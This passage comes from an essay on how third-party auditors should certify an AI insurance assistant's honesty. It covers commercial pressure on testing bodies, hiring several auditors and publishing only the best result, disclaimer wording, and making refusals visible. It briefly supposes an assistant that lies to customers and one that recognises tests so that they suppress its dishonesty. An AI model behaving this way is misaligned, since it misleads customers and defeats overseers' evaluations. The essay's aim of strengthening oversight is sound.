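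Narrow certificates also weaken the insurer's reason to provide better evidence. A field sample costs money and exposes private chats. If 3,000 staged questions are enough to earn a certificate it can advertise, the insurer may never agree to a field sample. Refusing to issue the narrow certificate gives the insurer a reason to open its records.

The better choice depends on whether the narrow claim still concerns customers. "Fewer than 1 routine conversation in 1,000 contained a lie" is useful to most of them, so the issuer should publish it with its exceptions. If the issuer can only describe what happened in tests, it should publish a test report, not a certificate. If it also has evidence that the tests suppress dishonesty, the insurer should not print even the test result beside the chat window, because customers would draw a conclusion that the issuer has reason to doubt.

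### Commercial pressure

The insurer pays the testing body and can hire another one next year. A testing body that often refuses certificates may lose business to one that refuses less, even if nobody asks it to change a result. Time pressure has a similar effect. The review of DeepMind's safety case took six people about four person-months, and Barrett and colleagues expect developers under intense commercial pressure to want something quicker. A testing body that accepts two weeks for work that needs three months will have to either disclaim or persuade itself that it has seen enough.

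An insurer can also hire several testing bodies and publish only the best result. Suppose an assistant that fails the standard has a 5% chance of passing any one audit. If five testing bodies each draw their own sample, the chance that at least one passes the assistant is about 23%, and any certificate that resulted would look sound by itself. The insurer should therefore have to disclose every testing body it has hired for that version, and the issuer should print the number of bodies on the certificate.

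The contract can remove some of the pressure. The insurer should pay the full fee in advance, whatever the outcome, and should not be able to end the contract to prevent publication. The issuer should also publish how many of its engagements ended in each of the four opinions. Readers would have good reason to question an issuer that has never refused a certificate, although it may just have had good clients.

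Issuers can also refuse too readily. A cautious issuer may use a disclaimer to protect its reputation, because a certificate can turn out to be false but hardly anyone can prove a disclaimer wrong. An issuer that disclaims should have to explain which evidence it lacked and how it tried to get it. Under the IAASB's rules, an auditor who can't perform one procedure has no grounds for a disclaimer if another procedure would supply the evidence.

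### Publishing a refusal

If an issuer refuses a certificate without saying so, customers may assume the audit is still under way or that the assistant passed. Even a published refusal can be easy to miss. Apollo's statement about Opus 4.6 is on page 119 of a document of more than 200 pages, under the heading "External testing from Apollo Research". Someone who reads only the table of contents would think Apollo had completed its tests. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of the system card, says the outcome was "buried as a procedural footnote".

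An auditor has to put the words "Disclaimer of Opinion" or "Adverse Opinion" in the heading. When she disclaims, she must also write that the company engaged her to audit its accounts, instead of writing that she audited them. For the insurance assistant, a disclaimer might read:

"The insurer engaged us to assess whether version 3 of the assistant is honest with customers. We express no opinion (a disclaimer of opinion) because the insurer did not let us read customers' chats and the assistant may have recognised our tests. This is neither a pass nor a finding that the assistant is dishonest. To reach a conclusion, we would need a random sample of at least 10,000 chats."

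The last sentence follows Vishwarupe and colleagues' advice that auditors specify what evidence would settle a claim they cannot determine. An adverse opinion should be just as plain: "Version 3 does not meet our standard. We confirmed lies in 40 of 10,000 random chats, and the standard allows fewer than 1 in 1,000."

The issuer should leave reassuring details out of a disclaimer. The IAASB bars auditors who disclaim an opinion from adding their usual discussion of key audit matters, since this could make the accounts seem more credible than they are. Auditors must still report any other problems they know of. By the same reasoning, the insurance disclaimer should mention a lie that the testers found, but not the 2,999 honest answers, which belong in a separate technical record for researchers. A strict auditor would omit a remark like Apollo's that it had found no egregious misalignment,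 because a developer could quote it without the rest.

The issuer should show the insurer the wording before publication and correct any factual errors, but the insurer should have no veto. The issuer can open a public registry entry on the day the insurer hires it, giving a date by which it will publish an opinion, so that readers can see if none appears. If the insurer cancels the audit, the issuer should record this in the entry, for example with "The insurer ended this audit on 12 June, before we reached a conclusion."
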